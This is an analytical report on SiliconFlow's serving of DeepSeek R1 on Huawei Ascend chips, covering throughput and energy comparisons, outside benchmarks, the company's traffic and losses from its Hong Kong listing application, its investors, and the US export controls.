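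CloudMatrix384's 559 kilowatts come to about 1.46 kilowatts for each of its 384 chips. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip, excluding the network between servers. Based on these figures and the decode results, CloudMatrix384 produces roughly a fifth fewer R1 tokens per unit of energy than H100s do, a much smaller gap than with the GB200. Decoding a million output tokens would take about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, which costs very little compared with the 16 yuan SiliconFlow charged for them at launch.

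### What changed in production

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (xDeepServe team at Huawei, 2025) describes Huawei Cloud's live service. The paper was first published in August 2025 and has since been revised. xDeepServe is Huawei's in-house serving system, and SiliconFlow had no stated part in it. The paper therefore shows what the hardware can do in daily use but doesn't measure SiliconFlow's service.

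Reported throughput rose to 2,400 tokens per second per chip at about 50 ms per token. The team used 2,048-token prompts and answers of the same length, and started decoding all requests at the same time. About 90 per cent of the model's guessed tokens were right. If 70 per cent had been right, the rate Zuo and colleagues assumed, the same run would have produced about 2,150 tokens per second per chip at 56 ms per token.

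Customers' requests vary more in length. In a test with a representative production workload, prompts averaged 13,000 tokens and ran up to 64,000, while answers averaged 2,100. On 128 chips, the service took 0.9 seconds to return the first token and 34.8 ms for each later one, just inside Huawei's usual target of 35 ms. The xDeepServe team did not publish throughput for this workload, but it was probably well below 2,400, because longer prompts need more cache and a tighter latency limit allows fewer answers at once.

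In production, users' requests also loaded the experts unevenly. In one layer of R1, the busiest expert received 30 times as many tokens as the average, and every other chip had to wait for it. Huawei's software now regularly counts the tokens and copies busy experts to spare slots on other chips, which made a pass through the model more than 40 per cent faster. Irregular delays in launching the model's computation sometimes exceeded 100 ms. To reduce these delays, the team tied each process to its own processor core, stored compiled code for reuse and manually scheduled Python's memory clean-up.

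Spreading the experts across many chips also makes the system fragile, because a single failed chip can stop the whole decode group. At first the team restarted the entire cluster after a fault. Later the team could restart prefill and decode separately, shrink a damaged decode group to keep it running, and repeat a single step after a brief network failure.

Huawei uses both the 910B and the 910C for prefill but only CloudMatrix384's 910Cs for decode. According to the xDeepServe paper, decode needs CloudMatrix384's fast network to meet the 35 ms limit. If SiliconFlow's first service ran on 910Bs, it decoded without that network and probably did not come near the June figures. The CloudMatrix384 results cannot confirm Huawei Cloud's February claim of parity.

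### Tests by outsiders

Engineers at the online retailer JD.com ran R1 on 16 older 910B chips and on eight 910Cs. In *xLLM Technical Report* (2025), they compared their own inference engine, xLLM, with Huawei's MindIE and with vLLM-Ascend, the version of vLLM for Ascend chips. On the 910Bs, xLLM produced about 1.7 times as many tokens as MindIE and 12 times as many as vLLM-Ascend. On the 910Cs, it was about 1.4 times as fast as MindIE, and vLLM-Ascend could not meet the latency limit.

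In another test, with prefill and decode separated, xLLM reached 11,352 tokens per second and MindIE 8,476, at 100 ms per token. JD.com had an interest in making its own engine look good, and it made no comparison with Nvidia. But a twelvefold difference on identical chips is too large to explain by favourable settings alone. It shows how much of Ascend's speed depends on the engine, which is the part of the system SiliconFlow works on.

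*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) is the most independent account, but it covers DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a later mixture-of-experts model, rather than R1. Yu used vLLM-Ascend to run a text version and a version that also reads images on 16 Ascend 910 devices at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. He had to make twelve changes to the software to get both working. One fault had silently corrupted the model's output.

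Under sustained load, the chips sometimes failed with memory errors that Yu could not trace, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. He expects later releases to fix several of the faults. Total throughput for the text model peaked at about four parallel streams of requests and fell at six. These are rough, uncontrolled observations from one machine with one engine.

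Both models eventually ran correctly, and the image version matched or exceeded its reference scores on two standard tests. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable and that most of the cost of using it is engineering work. Huawei and SiliconFlow could assign dozens of specialists to R1, but a university group or an ordinary company usually has to rely on the public software.

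## From the launch to the listing application, 2025 to 2026

### Growth in traffic

In April 2026 SiliconFlow's platform processed an average of 578.5 billion tokens a day, up from 163.1 billion in December 2025 and 47.8 billion in December 2024. On its busiest day in April it passed one trillion tokens for the first time. These counts come from SiliconFlow, and the audit of its accounts does not cover them.

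Most of the growth came late. The company reported about 100 billion tokens a day in mid-February 2025, two weeks after the Ascend launch. Frost & Sullivan, the consultancy it hired, estimates that China processed 2,426 trillion tokens in 2025 and that SiliconFlow's share was 1.5 per cent. That is about 36 trillion tokens, or an average of about 100 billion a day. The rush to try R1 therefore seems to have raised traffic to a level that lasted for much of the year.

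The company in fourth place had a share of 1.5 per cent, which suggests that a few much larger companies dominate the market. Frost & Sullivan also expects China to process 53.2 quintillion tokens in 2030. That would be about 100 million tokens a day per person, so the forecast deserves little weight.

Registered users rose only from 9.2 million to 10.3 million in the first four months of 2026, so the extra traffic came mainly from heavier use. SiliconFlow says that customers using more than a trillion tokens a month first appeared in 2026 and already account for over half of its traffic. April's volume was about 17 trillion tokens, so there can be at most 17 such customers. One is probably a coding company that, according to the application, uses on the order of 100 billion tokens a day. By contrast, the 716,012 customers who paid for tokens in 2025 spent an average of RMB 20 each.

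### Idle chips and free vouchers

| RMB million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Token sales | 0.5 | 14.3 |
| Dedicated instances | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| Software installed at customers' sites | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Total revenue | 7.3 | 55.3 |
| Cost of revenue | 4.5 | 68.6 |
| Gross profit or loss | 2.9 | −13.3 |
| Research and development | 64.5 | 209.2 |
| Selling and marketing | 6.4 | 83.7 |
| Loss for the year | 81.9 | 345.5 |

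SiliconFlow's gross margin in 2025 was minus 24 per cent, meaning it spent 1.24 yuan providing its products for every yuan it earned. Installed software had a gross margin of 82.5 per cent, so the loss came entirely from the public cloud. By subtraction, the cloud cost about RMB 64 million to run and brought in RMB 29.3 million, or 2.2 yuan spent for each yuan earned, down from 3.7 in 2024.

Rented computing made up 86.9 per cent of the cost of revenue. SiliconFlow mostly rented on short terms, which cost more per chip than long contracts, and it rented enough to keep the service available as users arrived. It pays for reserved chips even when they are idle, while many of its customers pay only for the tokens they use. For example, a server that costs 100 yuan an hour and could earn 150 yuan at full load would lose 40 yuan an hour at 40 per cent load. The company says use of its rented chips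 was still rising in 2025, and it plans to sell idle hours cheaply to laboratories and businesses whose jobs can wait.

The gross margin also excludes the cost of free tokens. SiliconFlow gave new users vouchers and recorded the RMB 54.2 million it spent on computing for them as a marketing expense. If it had counted this as a cost of revenue, the gross margin would have been minus 122 per cent. The company argues that the vouchers won customers and that the extra load helped its engineers find faults.

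Including the vouchers, the public cloud spent about four yuan for each yuan it earned. Based on Frost & Sullivan's traffic estimate, it spent roughly RMB 3.25 per million tokens and earned RMB 0.80. These averages cover many small, cheap models, so they do not show the cost of an R1 token.

Much of the remaining loss did not use cash. More than half of the research and development expense, RMB 113.3 million, was the accounting cost of share awards to staff. Excluding share awards and the interest recorded on investors' rights to sell back their shares, the year's loss was RMB 187.1 million. Operations used RMB 172.4 million in cash.

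### Which chips the money paid for

SiliconFlow spent RMB 159.1 million on computing in 2025, according to PwC's *Accountant's Report on Historical Financial Information*, part of the listing application. About RMB 60 million of this went on serving paying customers and RMB 54 million on the vouchers. Research probably took most of the other RMB 45 million. PwC reports the spending as a single item and does not divide it by make of chip, so outsiders cannot work out from the accounts what an Ascend token cost, or whether it cost less than an Nvidia one.

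SiliconFlow's payments to Huawei are the nearest available measure of its Ascend use, though an imprecise one, because telecom companies and other clouds may also have rented it Ascend servers. It bought RMB 12.6 million of computing from Huawei in 2025, about 8 per cent of its total computing purchases. That is a modest sum for a company that became known for running DeepSeek on Huawei's chips, and would have paid for a little over two months of the 80 H800 servers that Yuan turned down.

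Huawei was also a customer. PwC reports that Huawei bought RMB 7.1 million of installed software that year, making it SiliconFlow's second-largest customer. The largest, at RMB 7.5 million, was an unnamed Chinese designer of AI and graphics chips. Together the two provided more than a quarter of SiliconFlow's revenue and over half of its software sales. Both probably wanted popular models to run well on their own hardware. SiliconFlow thus profits most clearly from Chinese chips by selling software to the companies that make them.

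SiliconFlow leases both foreign and Chinese chips and runs them side by side. Its engine supports Nvidia, AMD and five Chinese makes: Ascend, MetaX, Moore Threads, Hygon and Alibaba's T-Head. In July 2025 it began selling tokens from Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, running on MetaX chips. SiliconFlow reports more than 1,000 output tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on Moore Threads' S5000. That is about half the 910C's result for R1, though the latency limits may have differed.

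In presenting its technology, the company says its software gives Chinese chips throughput and accuracy comparable to those of advanced foreign ones. But in its risk warnings to investors, it says some US companies make chips with much better performance and adaptability. It adds that foreign supply is not a critical bottleneck, because it can use both Chinese and foreign chips. The claims about performance are easier to reconcile for R1, on which a carefully tuned 910C came fairly close to an H100, than for most other models, which get less attention from Huawei's engineers.

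SiliconFlow also expects its costs to fall as it runs a larger share of its computing on Chinese chips, which are cheaper. This suggests that it still used foreign chips for a substantial part of its computing in mid-2026.

### Investors and the listing

Huawei was a shareholder in SiliconFlow before it became the company's launch partner. Its investment fund, Hubble, joined a funding round agreed in May 2024, more than eight months before the Ascend service opened.

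| Round | Agreed | Raised (RMB million) | Value after the round (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angel+ | May 2024 and January 2025 | 66 | 566 |
| Pre-A | January 2025 | 71 | 985 |
| A | May and June 2025 | 286 | 2,286 |
| A+ | February and March 2026 | 220 | 3,120 |
| B | April 2026 | 520 | 5,020 |
| B+ | June 2026 | 740 | 7,740 |

Investors signed the pre-A round on 16 January 2025, four days before DeepSeek released R1. By May, when Alibaba led the next round, SiliconFlow's valuation had doubled to RMB 2 billion, excluding the new investment. The company credits the increase mainly to its deployment of R1 and V3 on Chinese chips. The timing fits, but millions of users also joined in those months, and DeepSeek had made investors more interested in Chinese AI companies in general. The Ascend service may have mattered mostly because it brought SiliconFlow to investors' attention.

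At the time of the filing, Alibaba held 7.42 per cent of the shares and Hubble held 4.07 per cent. Alibaba and Hubble's parent, Huawei, both design AI chips, rent computing to SiliconFlow and run clouds that compete with it. SiliconFlow calls itself independent, which is a more accurate description of its choice of chips and models than of its ownership. Two state-linked funds also invested in June 2026, one controlled by Beijing's Haidian district and the other managed by the state-owned operator China Unicom.

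That month SiliconFlow also agreed to pay RMB 44.5 million for a portfolio of OneFlow's intellectual property. PwC lists OneFlow as a company controlled by Yuan, SiliconFlow's founder, so the payment goes to his own business. He evidently regained OneFlow after the sales of 2023. OneFlow had lent SiliconFlow staff and supplied more than half of its purchases in 2024. Yuan had also taken on and then forgiven RMB 11 million that SiliconFlow owed OneFlow for services in 2023.

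Because it needed chips, SiliconFlow made a much larger commitment in June 2026, when it signed a five-year contract for computing power worth RMB 3,491 million. The monthly average of about RMB 58 million is more than the company earned in all of 2025, and the total is 1.8 times what it had raised from investors. PwC describes the supplier only as a third party and does not identify the chips. A long contract should lower the rent per chip, but SiliconFlow will find it harder to cut its costs if customers leave.

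SiliconFlow filed to list under Chapter 18C of Hong Kong's listing rules, which admits technology companies that cannot meet the usual financial tests. It applied as a "pre-commercial" company because the commercial category requires HK$250 million in revenue, roughly four times what it earned in 2025. The company expects to reach that level in 2026. Its monthly revenue from abroad passed US$1 million in May, about as much as the whole company earned in all of 2024.

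The exchange had not approved the listing when it published the draft. Under the exchange's rules, the application lapses after six months, at the end of December 2026, unless the company renews it. The day before the filing, investors gave up their right to sell back their shares, but they regain it if the listing fails. For funding rounds up to 2025, PwC puts the buyback price at the original investment plus 8 per cent a year, payable if the company has not listed by the end of 2030.

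### US rules and Ascend supply after the launch

The US government changed the rules for SiliconFlow's suppliers several times after the launch. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20, the chip designed to comply with the 2023 limits, in China. That summer it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then the Chinese authorities were questioning Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it.

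On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule and warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips without permission could break US law. The department reasoned that the chips were probably designed or made with US technology in breach of the controls. The United States can do little to enforce this inside China, but the risk is greater for a company that sells to foreign customers, as SiliconFlow has done since June 2025.

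In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 has 141 GB of memory and the same arithmetic speed as the H100, more than six times that of the H20, so it is useful for training as well as inference. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The rule still required a licence and capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

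Estimates of Ascend output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Kessler gave his estimate while defending the controls and Bloomberg was reporting a company's target.

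Memory may limit Ascend production more than processors do, because the December 2024 rule cut Huawei off from new foreign supplies of high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that Huawei was relying on a stockpile and that Chinese memory makers could not soon replace it. The same month, Huawei announced that its next chip, the Ascend 950, would use memory Huawei had designed itself and support 8-bit floating-point numbers, which would remove the need to convert DeepSeek's weights to integers. Huawei would still need a factory that could make enough of the memory.

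### The dispute over the controls

Critics argue that the controls have helped create a Chinese rival to Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the policy a failure in May 2025 and said it had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. Huang has an interest in this view because Nvidia wants to sell to China, but parts of SiliconFlow's history support it. The company says it began adapting its engine to other chips in December 2023, two months after Washington banned unlicensed sales of the H800. By 2026 the engine supported five Chinese makes of chip, and chip companies were among SiliconFlow's best customers.

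It is harder to show that the controls caused the change. The first Ascend 910 came out before the broad chip rules but after the earlier US sanctions on Huawei. SiliconFlow also gives lower rent as a reason to use Chinese chips. Lower rent might have attracted the company under any rules, but the controls may have raised the rent on Nvidia chips in China by making them scarce.

Defenders of the controls reply that the aim is to limit how much computing power China has. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that the total computing power of Huawei's output that year was about 5 per cent of Nvidia's, and that the share would fall to 2 per cent by 2027. On this view, China can have a working Ascend service and still be severely short of computing power.

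SiliconFlow's business is too small to settle that question. At the speeds Huawei and SiliconFlow measured for R1, serving all of SiliconFlow's traffic in April 2026 would have required between about 1,200 and 3,400 of the 910C chips, depending on the mix of input and output. A real service would need several times more to handle busy hours and long prompts, but it could still run on a small part of one year's Ascend production.

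Training on Ascend is a separate problem from inference, because a fault can hold up an entire training run, whereas an inference provider can divide its customers among independent groups of chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend, run into persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascend for inference. Liang had said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. SiliconFlow's business does not depend on making Ascend work for training.
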